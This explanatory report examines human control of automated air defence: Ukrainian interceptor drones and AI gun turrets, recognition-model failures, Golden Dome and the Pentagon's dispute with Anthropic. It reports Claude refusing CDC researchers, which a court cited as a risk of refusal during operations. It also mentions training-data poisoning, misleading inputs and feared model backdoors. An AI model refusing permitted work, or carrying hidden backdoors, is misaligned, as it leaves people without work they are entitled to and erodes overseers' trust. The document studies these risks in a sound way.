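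With the right figures, one could calculate when a human check is worth having. Suppose a computer proposes targets, and a fraction p of them are truly hostile. The operator rejects a fraction c of the wrong proposals and, by mistake, a fraction v of the right ones. Let a wrong shot cost F and a hostile weapon that gets through cost M. Compared with firing at every proposal, the check saves (1 − p)cF and costs pvM, so it is worthwhile if

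M/F < [(1 − p)/p] × (c/v).

The table applies this to two invented crews, an alert one that catches half of the wrong proposals and a passive one that catches 5%. Both crews also reject 5% of the right proposals. The second row uses the proportions of the American Patriot engagements in Iraq. Each entry is the largest M/F at which the check is still worth having.

| Hostile and friendly targets proposed | Alert crew | Passive crew |
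|---|---|---|
| 1 hostile, 2 friendly | 20 | 2 |
| 9 hostile, 2 friendly | 2.2 | 0.22 |
| 90 hostile, 2 friendly | 0.22 | 0.022 |
| 900 hostile, 2 friendly | 0.022 | 0.0022 |

In the second row, the alert crew is worth having as long as a weapon that gets through does less than about twice the harm of a wrong shot. In the last row, the crew's mistaken refusals do more harm than it prevents by stopping wrong shots, unless a weapon that gets through is almost harmless. The model assumes that every shot hits and that checking takes no time, and the second assumption makes the crew look more useful than it would be. Near Tehran there was no hostile cruise missile, so any check that made the operator wait could only have helped. The raids on the Truman's group and Kuwait were real, and a slow or nervous crew there could have let weapons through and people could have died.

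This calculation assumes the operator can only veto shots, but a person who can also start an engagement can cause wrong shots that the computer never proposed. The cases suggest separating the power to veto from the power to start an engagement. Outside a mass raid, a ship or battery could fire at an aircraft only if it met the computer's criteria for a hostile target and a person also judged it hostile. If the computer wrongly classifies one friendly aircraft in 1,000 as hostile, the person does so for one in 100, and their errors are independent, both will be wrong about only one in 100,000. Requiring both would also let more real threats through. If each recognises 95% of them, together they would approve shots at about 90%.

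It is difficult to make a human check independent of the computer. A person reading the same faulty IFF display as the computer adds little, as happened aboard the Gettysburg, but an officer in radio contact with the carrier who knows that two jets are due to land can add a great deal if somebody on the ship listens.

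## Interceptor drones and learned target recognition in Ukraine

Ukraine closed its airspace to civil flights when Russia invaded in February 2022, so its air defence crews don't have to tell airliners from missiles, as the operator near Tehran did. They do, however, have a huge number of targets to deal with. Russia launched more than 63,000 attack drones and 2,100 missiles in the first nine months of 2026, according to UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine's New AI-Powered Turret—Sky Sentinel—Is Already Shooting Down Russia's Fastest Drones*. Most of the drones are cheap decoys or Shaheds, an Iranian design that Russia now builds itself under the name Geran.

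Ukraine has responded mainly with interceptor drones, small aircraft that ram the attacker or explode beside it. Defence24's *Race for the skies* traces these drones to a competition that Brave1, the state's defence technology cluster, held in April 2024. An interceptor costs $3,000 to $5,000, while a Patriot missile costs over $3 million, according to Military Times' *Novel interceptor drones bend air-defense economics in Ukraine's favor* (2026). Ukraine has also begun to install machine-gun turrets that aim themselves. The turrets and the newer interceptors recognise targets with software trained on examples, whereas Phalanx relies mainly on a target's speed and heading.

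### Who chooses the target and who steers

Most interceptors still have a pilot. After a radar or acoustic sensor detects the Shahed, the pilot flies the interceptor toward it, identifies it through the interceptor's camera, and steers into it. A commander known as Phoenix runs drone operations for Lazar's Group, one of Ukraine's most effective interceptor units. He told Military Times in March 2026 that his pilots mostly flew manually, because AI features "are nice, but sometimes they just aren't working".

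When pilots use automation, it often covers only the last few seconds of an interception. The pilot marks the Shahed on the camera feed, and software tracks it and steers the drone into it, even if jamming cuts the radio link. Because a person has already chosen the target, a software fault usually results in a miss. The greater danger is that the software switches to another object that crosses the camera's view, such as a second interceptor.

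Faster targets make this help more valuable. The Sting, a widely used interceptor, flies at about 300 km/h and can chase a propeller-driven Shahed, which flies at about 185 km/h, from behind. If the camera shows the Shahed clearly from 300 metres, the pilot has about nine seconds to steer. A jet-powered drone at 400 km/h would outrun the Sting, so the Sting would have to meet it head-on. The two would approach each other at 700 km/h, leaving the pilot a second and a half to steer from the same distance.

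A system from the Ukrainian start-up MaXon Systems automates much more. *Next-generation interceptors*, from Ukraine's Ministry of Defence, says that an operator watches the tracks, selects one and orders the attack. The drone then flies to the target, identifies it and hits it. The ministry says this automates 95% of the interception cycle, but the remaining 5% includes the choice of target. RazomUA's *One Click—and the Drone Flies Itself* adds that the operator can cancel the attack any time before impact. A person is therefore in the loop when the attack begins and on the loop while the drone is flying.

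In this arrangement, the operator picks a track on a screen, and the software must later identify the same object in the camera's view, which it could get wrong. In Hawley's account of the 2003 F/A-18 shootdown, a Patriot interceptor was launched at a missile that did not exist and homed in on Lieutenant White's jet instead. An operator watching the drone's video could notice that the software had picked the wrong object, but this would be harder while supervising several drones at once.

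The turrets leave people even less to do. Sky Sentinel, which costs about $150,000, carries a heavy machine gun. Radar provides a search area, a camera finds the object, and software distinguishes a Shahed from a bird, tracks the target and calculates how far ahead of it to aim. UNITED24 Media writes that the operator "simply monitors the system". Babel's *Ukrainian military shoots down Russian jet UAVs from robotic turrets* reports that Yurii Ihnat, the Ukrainian Air Force's spokesman, said the turrets can open fire without an operator's direct intervention. Neither account makes clear whether crews in Kyiv let them do so or approve each burst.

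Other Ukrainian crews still decide whether to fire. In 2025, The Gaze's *How Ukrainian air defense learned to shoot down drones using neural networks* described software that recommended targets on operators' tablets but did not normally launch weapons itself, because it might confuse friend and foe.

Twelve turrets were in place by early October 2026. Daily Sabah's *Ukraine using AI-enabled robot guns to counter Russian drones* reports that Ihnat told Agence France-Presse they reach about one kilometre and need favourable conditions and a suitable angle of approach. Together they can cover at most 38 square kilometres, and Kyiv covers about 840, so they can defend a bridge or a power station but not the city. A drone flying at 400 km/h crosses one kilometre in nine seconds, so the person monitoring a gun can do more by switching it off before a friendly aircraft arrives than by judging each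 target.

### What the figures measure

Ukraine's air force told Military Times in March that interceptor drones accounted for a third of the Russian aerial targets the country destroyed. Over Kyiv, they made more than 70% of Shahed kills in February. Nationwide that month, they flew about 6,300 sorties and destroyed more than 1,500 drones, or roughly one for every four sorties. President Volodymyr Zelensky had earlier put their success rate above 60%. Both figures could be right if Zelensky's excludes sorties that never found a target. By May, the number of drones destroyed per month had passed 3,500, according to UNN's *Next-generation interceptors*.

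A small share of crews makes many of the interceptions. Delo.ua's *Понад половина перевірених екіпажів дронів-перехоплювачів не збили жодної цілі у 2026 році* reports the air force deputy commander's statement that, of more than 300 interceptor crews, 170 had shot down no Shaheds in a year and only 66 had shot down more than ten. Ihnat explained that many of the crews were new. These results could support the case for automatic steering, which might let a novice hit what an expert hits, but Delo.ua points out that crews also need sensors and communications.

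Russia then began sending large numbers of jet-powered drones against Kyiv in late summer 2026, and most existing interceptors were too slow to catch them, according to Kyiv Independent's *New automatic gun turrets successfully down first Russian jet-powered drones*. The table compares how many jet-powered drones Ukraine stopped with its results against slower drones. The September figures come from UNN's *Ukrainian interceptors are already shooting down more than half of jet-powered "Shaheds"* and the October figures from UA.News' *Defense forces shot down more than 4,800 Russian drones in October 2026* (2026). The November figures come from Interfax-Ukraine's *Defense Forces neutralize over 3,000 Russian attack UAVs in first ten days* and UA.News' *Ukrainian air defense forces shot down 83% of Russian drones*.

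| Period in 2026 | Jet-powered drones stopped | Slower drones stopped |
|---|---|---|
| September | 55% | Over 90% |
| October | 66% | 89% |
| 1–10 November | 83% | 91% |
| 22–28 November | 77% | 91% |

These official percentages combine the work of aircraft, missiles, guns, interceptors and jamming, so they don't measure what recognition software contributed. Ukraine has not explained the improvement against jet-powered drones. Defence24's *Ukrainians found a way to deal with Russian jet-powered drones* (2026) gives better-organised interceptor units as the likely cause, which is plausible but still an inference.

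### The Intelic test

In late September 2026, the Dutch company Intelic tested a system for detecting and intercepting drones, according to LB.ua's summary of a Reuters report. After a radar detected an object, Intelic's program, Nexus, combined data from several companies' radars, cameras and other sensors and classified the object as hostile. A reconnaissance drone then used image recognition to confirm that the object was an enemy drone. A person decided to launch an AI-guided interceptor, which brought the target down. Intelic's chief executive, Maurits Korthals Altes, said the process could be fully autonomous.

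He is probably right in the narrow technical sense. By the time the person decided, software had already found the object, labelled it and confirmed the label, so full autonomy would require only removing the approval step. The person's decision was an independent check only if they examined the picture instead of accepting the label.

The test did not show how well the chain would reject a friendly object, because its only target represented an enemy. A program that classed everything in the sky as hostile would also have passed. A harder trial would include birds, light aircraft and Ukrainian drones, and count how many of them the system proposed to attack.

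Image recognition also identifies a drone's type more easily than its owner. In Ukraine, a Shahed's shape is good evidence that it is Russian because Russia launches so many of them there, but both armies fly small drones that look alike. Telling those apart requires a coded reply from the drone or a list of friendly flights. Nexus supplements Delta, Ukraine's battlefield management system, and a connection between such systems could supply that list if units kept it up to date.

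Intelic offers two arguments for speed, which support delegating different amounts to software. Anika Kempter, one of its engineers, said that in Ukraine, communication between people can take several minutes between detecting a drone and trying to shoot it down. Sharing tracks automatically would remove most of that delay and still let a person approve the launch. Korthals Altes pointed to jet drones, which sometimes leave only a few seconds for the decision. Human approval may take too long in those cases.

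### How a recognition model learns

To train a recognition model, people first label a large collection of images as "Shahed", "bird", "aircraft" and so on. The network starts with random weights, so its first outputs are arbitrary. For each image, the training program takes the probability p that the network assigned to the correct label and computes a penalty, commonly −ln p, which is 1.61 when p is 20% and 0.11 when p is 90%. The program then adjusts all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the penalty, and repeats this over the whole collection many times. Finally, the developers test the network on images they held back from training.

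Developers do not give the network a description of a Shahed's wing. It may learn to rely on the wing, or on the grey winter sky behind most of the Shaheds in the training images if that reduces the training error equally well. The images held back for testing usually have the same grey sky, so developers cannot determine from a good test result which feature the network relies on.

The confidence score is easy to misread. In a common design, the network calculates a raw score z for each label and converts the scores into percentages by dividing e^z for each label by the sum of e^z over all labels. Raw scores of 5 for "Shahed", 1 for "bird" and 0 for "aircraft" give "Shahed" 97.6%. So do raw scores of 1, −3 and −4, because only the differences between them count. The model can therefore give the same confidence score when the evidence for every label is weaker. The percentages must also add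 up to 100, so a model with these three labels divides them among "Shahed", "bird" and "aircraft" even if the camera shows a balloon.

A score of 90% is useful if about nine in ten objects with that score match their label. Developers can check this on test images, but the result depends on the mix of friendly and hostile objects, as it did with Patriot in Iraq. Suppose half the test objects were Shaheds and half were friendly drones, and a unit then uses the model where friendly drones outnumber Shaheds 100 to 1. If the model confuses the two as often as it did in the test, an object scored 90% likely to be a Shahed has about an 8% chance of being one.

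Unfamiliar conditions cause worse errors, because the score may stop being meaningful. ARI, a US policy group, gives the example of a model trained on overhead images of Houston, which would do poorly on images of Russia or Germany. For an interceptor, the change could be fog, snow or a low sun. A model trained mostly on footage of Shaheds from behind, filmed by pilots chasing them, may fail when an interceptor meets one head-on. New aircraft types cause the same problem, as do friendly aircraft missing from the training data.

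An enemy can create unfamiliar conditions on purpose. Russia has fitted some drones with rear-facing infrared lights to blind interceptor pilots, according to Military Times, and foam-and-plywood decoys make up about a third of its mass attacks. A decoy can succeed even if the model correctly recognises it as a Russian drone, because the interceptor that destroys it can't then be used against a Shahed. ARI also warns that an enemy could corrupt the training data or design inputs that mislead the model.

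ARI argues that these errors come without warning, because the model can be confident when it is wrong, and neither the operator nor the software can reliably tell at the time. This is a little too pessimistic, because engineers have methods for flagging images that differ from the training data, and a person can check the flagged targets. But engineers can test these methods only on the kinds of unusual images they have thought of.

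### Fixed rules on speed and course

As with Phalanx, a commander who knows a turret's fixed limits on target speed and course can keep friendly aircraft outside those limits, but a learned model has no such limits to plan around.

A camera can use shape to tell a propeller-driven Shahed from a light aircraft, which a speed test cannot do. For slow drones like the Shahed, a learned model may make fewer mistakes than a rule that everyone understands, and this is the best argument for accepting some opacity.

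A turret can combine the two by firing only at objects that pass a fixed test of height, course and position and that the model also recognises as hostile. The model's unforeseen errors can then affect only objects that have already passed the test. The commander still cannot list those errors but can limit where they do harm. This limit does little if it is as broad as the one UNITED24 Media described in *AI Powered Turret That Hunts Russian Drones*, under which any drone or missile approaching a Ukrainian city automatically becomes a target.

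### Why opacity and autonomy compound

In Wood and Rebera's example of the wrongly flagged person, a human check stopped the opaque system's error. A commander who knows an autonomous system's faults can contain them by limiting where and when it operates. Wood and Rebera argue that opacity and autonomy make each other more dangerous, because a system with both properties weakens both protections. If such a system also flies beyond radio range, nobody can call it back.

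In an invented example, a model wrongly labels 100 harmless objects as hostile. If the commander knows what kinds of mistakes the model makes, limits on its use prevent 90% of these objects from becoming targets. If the model is opaque, the limits are partly guesswork and prevent only 20%. In either case, a person then checks each remaining target and rejects half.

| | Wrong shots with a human check | Wrong shots without one |
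|---|---|---|
| Known faults | 5 | 10 |
| Opaque model | 40 | 80 |

Opacity adds 35 wrong shots when an operator checks the targets and 70 when nobody does, so the risks of opacity and of removing the operator compound. This argument depends on the operator actually catching wrong targets. If the operator rejects only 5% of them, removing the operator changes little, because the opaque model makes 76 wrong shots with the operator and 80 without. Hawley described Patriot crews like this, so requiring an operator's approval does not by itself answer Wood and Rebera's objection.

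Despite this argument, they would allow opaque systems in some cases. They say a commander should avoid such systems by default, and first try a predictable one or hand the task to subordinates. But they treat judgement as a resource that fatigue and overload use up, so a commander who expects to run out may delegate. One option is to hand over the full targeting cycle for a limited set of targets, such as incoming missiles and drones. They add that anyone who delegates should finish the day with almost no judgement left, since otherwise the delegation was unnecessary.

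This reasoning suits mass attacks better than fast ones. Russia sent an average of 273 drones a day in late November, which could exhaust a commander. But even a well-rested operator may have only a few seconds to respond to a jet drone, and conserving their capacity for judgement does not give them more time. The advice to end the day nearly exhausted also seems unwise in air defence, because the largest raid may come last. Tired people often misjudge how tired they are, and Wood and Rebera themselves note that automation bias can distort a commander's view of the risks of delegating.

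### What the remedies can establish

A common way to explain a model's answer is to map the parts of the image that most affected the answer. If the map shows that the model relied on the sky instead of the wing, an engineer can add better images and retrain the model. The map does not establish that the answer was right, and an operator cannot study it in a few seconds. Experiments by Dzindolet and colleagues also suggest that explanations can make people trust an aid more than they should.

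Wood and Rebera see explanations as one way to get to know a system, much as a handler learns to read an animal. This experience is valuable, but some of it goes out of date each time the system is retrained.

A confidence threshold lets the system fire only when the model's score is above a set level. With recorded data, developers can measure how many wrong shots a higher threshold prevents and how many hostile drones it lets through. Suppose a model labels 20 friendly drones "Shahed", 15 with scores between 80% and 95% and five with higher scores. Raising the threshold from 80% to 95% would stop the system from firing at the 15, but it could still fire at the other five. The threshold filters out errors with low scores, but many errors caused by unfamiliar conditions have high scores.

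A second sensor helps most if it works on a different physical principle. Fog that hides a drone from a camera has much less effect on radar, and a bird that resembles a small drone on radar looks different on video. Agreement between the two sensors is good evidence that an object exists and is of a certain type, but weaker evidence that it is hostile, since a Ukrainian drone would also register as a drone on both. The value of the second sensor depends on how often both are wrong at the same time, as the two Patriot batteries of 2003 showed.

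Field trials can show how often a system works under the trial's conditions, but detecting rare mistakes takes far more testing. To show with 95% confidence that a system attacks fewer than one in 1,000 harmless objects, testers need about 3,000 encounters with such objects and no mistakes. The published trials of MaXon's system covered single targets, according to RazomUA, so they provide little evidence of how it would perform against a raid by dozens of drones.

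Defence Minister Mykhailo Fedorov said in Censor.NET's *Україна вдвічі збільшила збиття "шахедів" дронами-перехоплювачами* that after every large attack, Ukraine's forces review the routes of missiles and drones, where they were intercepted and why some got through. Such reviews are good at finding missed Shaheds because those leave damage, but a friendly drone that disappears during a raid is easier to overlook. The reviews would show how safe the target-recognition software is only if someone also found out what happened to every lost Ukrainian drone.

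ARI wants the US Congress to make suppliers document their tests, training data and known failures before they win a contract. A buyer in Kyiv or Washington could then check whether a model had been trained or tested on snowy scenes, but the documents would not cover failures that nobody had found.

### The case for delegation and the practitioners' doubts

Katola (2026) reports in *Ukraine's new interceptor drone moves toward mass production after first kills* that fast Russian drones can cut the reaction time of mobile gun crews from about a minute to as little as six seconds. ARI wants the law to require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous lethal engagement, but would exempt time-critical defensive systems. Automation also reduces the need for trained pilots and can keep an interceptor on course when jamming cuts its radio link.

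Delegation is also easier to defend because drones are materiel targets, with nobody aboard. If a turret destroys a Ukrainian interceptor by mistake, the loss is a few thousand dollars, while a Shahed that gets through may kill people. But a mistake could kill a crew when crewed aircraft are nearby, and Ukraine uses such aircraft against drones too. Commanders can fairly easily keep pilots from flying within a kilometre of a turret, but it's much harder to keep them out of the area where an interceptor with a 25-kilometre range might look for a target.

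American commanders draw a similar lesson. Defense One summed up Lieutenant General Gainey's August 2025 remarks as "act first, ask later", but he called for automatic engagement only if targets are accurately identified. He said "we will push the boundaries on that, because we have to", but considered it more important to add sensors, intelligence and people to the mission. The U.S. Army's *Sky Sentinel* (2026) recommends that the service adopt cheap automated guns like Ukraine's, but notes that they have a short range and are vulnerable to bad weather.

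People who work with these systems are often less impressed. Marc Lange, who tests such technology by trying to make it fail, wrote in October 2026 under the name techwars (2026) that most interceptor demonstrations end with few or no target drones shot down. He blames sensors and control software that are hard to train and "tend to fool themselves or simply glitch". He adds that some suppliers have used language models to write code they no longer understand, which would make even their conventional software opaque to them.

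Lange does not list the demonstrations, so readers cannot check his claim about "most" of them. Ukraine's thousands of kills do not refute that claim, because pilots made many of them by hand. Ihnat, by contrast, said that artificial intelligence in the new turrets "has eliminated human error". The software may well aim better than a gunner, but people can still make errors when they choose its training images, set its limits and decide where the gun may fire.

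Ukraine has not published separate kill counts for manual flight, automatic steering and automatic identification, or a count of its own drones that its defences have shot down by mistake. Separate kill counts would make it much easier to judge how well the software works.

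## Golden Dome and the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Golden Dome is a US programme to defend the whole country against ballistic, hypersonic and cruise missiles, whereas each of Ukraine's turrets protects a single site, such as a bridge or a power station. *Gen. Michael Guetlein, Emil Michael Offer Update on Golden Dome* (Edwards, 2026) describes satellites that would track missiles anywhere in the world, several kinds of interceptor, and a command system to connect them. In March 2026 the programme's director, General Michael Guetlein, announced that the estimated cost had risen by $10 billion to $185 billion.

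Much of Golden Dome has yet to be built. DefenseScoop's *Initial Golden Dome tests focused on C2, software* (2026) reports that the first large tests checked software and the links between sensors and weapons. Novelly's *‘There is no Golden Dome’ unless Congress prioritizes funding, general warns* (2026) reports that the programme's leader was still asking Congress for money in August. Officials already cite Golden Dome as a reason to let AI fire on missiles, and an argument about this helped break the Pentagon's relationship with Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude.

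### Hitting a missile while its engines burn

The US Space Force is developing interceptors that would be based in low Earth orbit. La Nación's *General Guetlein, del Departamento de Guerra estadounidense* reports that the interceptors would attack missiles in the boost phase (while their engines are burning), as they coast through space, or as they glide. The Space Force has signed 20 agreements with 12 companies, worth up to $3.2 billion, and plans a first demonstration in 2028.

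The boost phase is an attractive time to intercept a missile because the exhaust is bright and the missile has not yet released its warheads or decoys, so one hit destroys everything it carries. But an intercontinental missile's engines burn for only about three to five minutes. Satellites need part of that time to detect the exhaust and calculate the missile's path, and the interceptor then has to reach the missile from wherever it is in orbit.

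A hypothetical example shows how much waiting for a human decision would shorten an interceptor's reach. Suppose a missile's engines burn for 180 seconds, detection and tracking take 40, and the interceptor averages 5 km per second. An interceptor that leaves immediately after tracking can reach a missile 700 km away, and each second spent deciding reduces that distance by 5 km. Interceptors in low orbit keep moving around the Earth, so most are out of range of any given launch site. The number needed to keep one in range is roughly proportional to the inverse square of its reach.

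| Time taken to decide | Reach of the interceptor | Interceptors needed, compared with no delay |
|---|---|---|
| None | 700 km | 1 |
| 15 seconds | 625 km | 1.25 times as many |
| 30 seconds | 550 km | 1.6 times as many |
| 60 seconds | 400 km | 3.1 times as many |

On these figures, human approval in the boost phase is possible but expensive, because the delay means more interceptors are needed. Waiting 15 seconds, the time that Prengaman and colleagues allowed for a manual decision on a warship, increases the number by a quarter, and waiting a minute triples it. The increase is smaller if the missile's engines burn for longer. After the engines stop, an intercontinental missile coasts for roughly another 20 minutes, so time pressure is a much weaker argument for automatic fire in that phase.

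### What officials want from AI

In April 2026 Guetlein described the planned shield as "layered, integrated, and automated". La Nación reported that Major General Mark Piper of NORAD, the US-Canadian air defence command, wanted to replace isolated systems that wait for human decisions with a network that responds in milliseconds. In September, Aviation Week's *Golden Dome Czar Sees AI Role To Speed Up Decision-Making* reported that senior military leaders saw a key role for AI in the command system. These statements leave open which decisions the AI would make, since software can speed up decisions either by sorting tracks for a person or by firing without human approval.

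The same month, the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology for the armed forces, asked industry for a "Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine", according to Military Times. The software would combine radar, satellite images, live video and classified intelligence reports to identify threats from space and missiles. It would have to show results within five seconds of receiving data, and preferably within two. Each alert would carry a confidence score and could go to an analyst in the loop, a supervisor on the loop or an automated process.

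A five-second delay is acceptable for warning a crew or choosing an interceptor, but far too long for steering one, because a missile at five times the speed of sound flies about 8.5 km in that time. The required data rate, 20 to 30 megabytes a minute with occasional bursts, is only about that of one high-definition video stream. Other software would therefore probably have filtered the radar and satellite data first, and its mistakes would carry over to the new tool.

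The request is for software that finds patterns "far beyond the capabilities of human analysis alone". An analyst alerted to such a pattern cannot check it by following the same reasoning and would need separate evidence, which there may be no time to find. The confidence scores would also be hard to test because real missile attacks on the United States are too rare to provide data, so developers would have to rely on simulations and on launches elsewhere.

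### The December exchange and the offered exceptions

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the undisputed facts about Anthropic's work with the Pentagon. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon gave Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's usage policy for military customers had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two prohibitions.

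Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, led the talks for the Pentagon. In early December he asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, a hypothetical question. If hypersonic missiles were flying toward the United States and Claude could help stop them, would the company refuse because of its rule on autonomous weapons? Albergotti (2026) published the first account in *Pentagon’s Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks*. People familiar with the administration told him that Amodei said the Pentagon should check with Anthropic during the attack. People familiar with the company's view said it had offered an exception for missile defence. A spokesman called the first version "patently false" and said every draft of Anthropic's contract language had allowed missile defence.

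The Pentagon's version varied in later accounts. *The hypothetical nuclear attack that escalated the Pentagon’s showdown with Anthropic*, a Washington Post story carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer, cites a defence official who placed the exchange in January and described an intercontinental missile. The official summarised Amodei's answer as an offer to work it out if the Pentagon called. In a March court declaration, Michael dated the meeting to 4 December and said the Pentagon "would have to call Anthropic in real time" to get an exception to one of the company's red lines.

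Both sides may be describing the same offer. Someone would have had to call Anthropic if the contract prohibited autonomous weapons and the company was willing to make exceptions on request, but not if the contract already contained the exception. Michael's later remarks partly support Anthropic. SecurityWeek's *Pentagon’s Chief Tech Officer Says He Clashed With AI Company Anthropic* quotes him as saying on a podcast that the company offered an exception for the hypersonic missile, then another for a drone swarm. He rejected this approach because he could not predict every use of AI for the next 20 years.

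A phone call would not have been technically necessary. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that the limits were purely contractual. Anthropic could not see the Pentagon's prompts, and could not change or shut down a model after delivering it. An officer could have used Claude against the missiles and left any contract dispute for later. The court also found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in military operations beyond its usage policy.

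### From "all lawful uses" to a supply-chain risk

On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that every Pentagon contract for AI services allow "any lawful use". Senator Warren's office pointed out that the Pentagon had accepted Anthropic's two limits only six months earlier. In emails that a court later released, Michael called the company's guardrails "just not workable" and denied that the military distinguished between defensive and offensive weapons, according to The Next Web's *The emails that broke Anthropic and the Pentagon apart* (2026). His view is plausible for Golden Dome, because an interceptor that can hit a rocket from orbit might also be able to hit a satellite. But if the distinction doesn't hold, his own argument that missile defence is a low-risk use is weaker.

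The two sides met on 24 February. Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but gave the company three days to accept his terms. If it refused, he would either declare it a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. Together, the threats treated Claude as both essential and a danger to national security. According to Albergotti, Amodei repeated at the meeting that Claude could be used to automate missile defence.

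Anthropic refused on 26 February. It said that new contract language "framed as compromise" would let the Pentagon disregard the safeguards at will, according to OPB's *Anthropic refuses to bend to Pentagon on AI safeguards* (2026). Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell said that no company would dictate how the Pentagon made operational decisions. He also said that the Pentagon did not want AI weapons "that operate without human involvement", according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. But Michael did not deny that the Pentagon wanted autonomous weapons, according to Pirate Wires, and he offered Golden Dome's orbital interceptors as an example.

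On 27 February President Donald Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products and gave the Pentagon six months to phase them out. Hegseth announced the supply-chain designation and told military contractors to end all business with the company. The formal designation followed on 3 March. It relied on a four-page memorandum in which Michael warned of "a black box controlled by a hostile party" that might contain hidden biases or backdoors. The next morning Michael emailed Amodei a new contract draft and wrote that they were "very close".

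### Two courts, two statutes

The Pentagon had used two statutes, so Anthropic brought two cases on 9 March. In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended the measures on 26 March and ruled for the company on 27 August. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records that the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, refused on 8 April to suspend the other designation. The court upheld it on 25 September. The comparison in the table follows Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*.

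| | California district court | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
| Source of the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Why the Pentagon acted | To punish public criticism | Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Result | Designation unlawful and blocked | Designation upheld, two votes to one |

By the time of these rulings, the Pentagon had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate Claude after delivery. The D.C. Circuit relied instead on what the company could do through training before delivery. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the majority found it reasonable to fear loss of life if Claude refused to cooperate during an operation. The majority did not require hostile intent, although the dissenting judge thought the statute did.

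One piece of evidence for this fear was that Claude had refused to answer researchers at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The court in California had found that the agency was using the ordinary commercial version and that Anthropic worked promptly to resolve the problem. The refusal is therefore weak evidence of how the military version would behave. The broader concern is reasonable, because training can leave a model with tendencies that users discover only when it refuses something. But this concern applies equally to other companies' models. The Pentagon conceded in California that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model.

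Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The government opposed the request on 18 November, saying the case raised no legal question of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to rehear the case because it has reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The court had announced no decision by early December, so the Pentagon could still exclude Anthropic under one statute, although an injunction blocked the designation under the other.

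### The missile with 90 seconds to go

Michael told the podcast that the United States might have only 90 seconds to respond to a Chinese hypersonic missile. He said that a human operator might not be able to identify the target by eye, but that automatic fire would carry little risk because it would take place in space against "something that's trying to get you".

Ninety seconds does not rule out a human decision. If an operator takes 15 seconds, 75 remain for the interceptor's flight, and whether that is enough depends on how far it has to go. Michael's point about eyesight has little to do with time. Crews identify missiles at such distances from processed sensor data, not by eye, and if the data are too poor to tell a missile from something harmless, an automatic system has the same problem. The Defense Innovation Unit admits in its request that existing tools "struggle to distinguish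 closely spaced objects".

In saying "trying to get you", he also assumes that the system has already identified the object correctly. In the boost phase, a rocket carrying a satellite or a crew can look much like a missile, and its destination may still be uncertain. A hypersonic glide missile is easier to recognise later by its manoeuvres, but by then it is usually in the upper atmosphere, not in space.

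The costs of a mistake differ greatly between this example and Michael's other one, in which a laser protects a base from drones.

| Mistake | Interceptor in space against a hypersonic missile | Laser at a base against a drone |
|---|---|---|
| Fires when nothing is there | Wastes an interceptor, opens a gap in the defence and may alarm another nuclear power | Uses some power and a few seconds, and may endanger an aircraft beyond the aiming point |
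| Fires at something harmless | Destroys a foreign satellite launcher or test missile, possibly with a crew aboard | Destroys a friendly drone, or injures people in a helicopter or light aircraft |
| Fails to fire at a real weapon | Lets a warhead reach a base or a city | Lets a drone reach sleeping soldiers |

The share of Patriot's shots that were wrong in 2003 depended heavily on how many friendly aircraft were in the sky. Suppose Golden Dome observes 300 harmless rocket launches a year and would wrongly fire at one in 1,000. If it stayed in automatic mode all year, the chance of at least one wrong shot would be about 26%. In most years there would be no attack, so every shot it took would be wrong. If a commander switched on automatic fire only during a three-day crisis, the system would observe two or three launches, and the chance would fall to about 0.25%.

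Limiting when the system can fire by itself therefore reduces the risk about a hundredfold in this example, without any improvement in the AI. But a crisis is the worst time to destroy a Chinese rocket by mistake, since Beijing might take it for the start of a war. Michael is right that an interceptor in space is unlikely to kill bystanders directly, but a single error could still lead to the kind of attack that Golden Dome is supposed to prevent.

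### The laser and the sleeping soldiers

Michael asked "who could oppose" an autonomous laser that protects sleeping soldiers from drones. This is the better of his examples. A laser does not use up an expensive interceptor on a false alarm, its useful range is short, and a base commander can restrict nearby flights and usually knows which friendly aircraft are due. Similar conditions made automatic fire acceptable aboard ships.

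But the laser hardly needs to be autonomous to stop a single drone. A Shahed flying at 185 km/h takes nearly a minute to cover 3 km, so one soldier on duty could check it and approve the shot while everyone else slept. The case for automatic fire is stronger against a swarm. If the laser needs five seconds to destroy each drone, it can destroy about 11 in that minute, but only about eight if it starts 15 seconds late. The soldier could avoid that delay by approving the swarm as a group, if the drones arrive together and no friendly aircraft is among them.

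Lasers can also endanger aircraft beyond the target, because light that misses the drone keeps going. If the laser points at a drone 100 metres up and 3 km away, the beam is about 670 metres high at a distance of 20 km, where an airliner might be descending toward a runway. The beam may be too weak by then to damage the aircraft but could still dazzle the pilots. A base near an airport would need to block the laser from firing in some directions, with no way for the AI to override the block.

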